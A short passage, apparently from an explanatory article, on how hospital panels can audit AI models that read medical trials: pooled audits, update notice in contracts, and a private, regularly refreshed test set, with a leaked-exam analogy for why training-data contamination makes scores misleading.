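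Hospitals can pool their audits of the same version and ask in the contract for advance notice of updates and a period in which the old version stays available. The panel can also keep a private set of papers with answers that people have already verified, so that a first retest takes an afternoon. It should add recent papers each time and never publish the set. Flemyng and Lenkewitz explain why with the example of two medical students, one who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper and one who scored 68% without seeing it. Similarly, if a model was trained on the test papers, the panel could learn little from its score about how it would perform on next month's trials.
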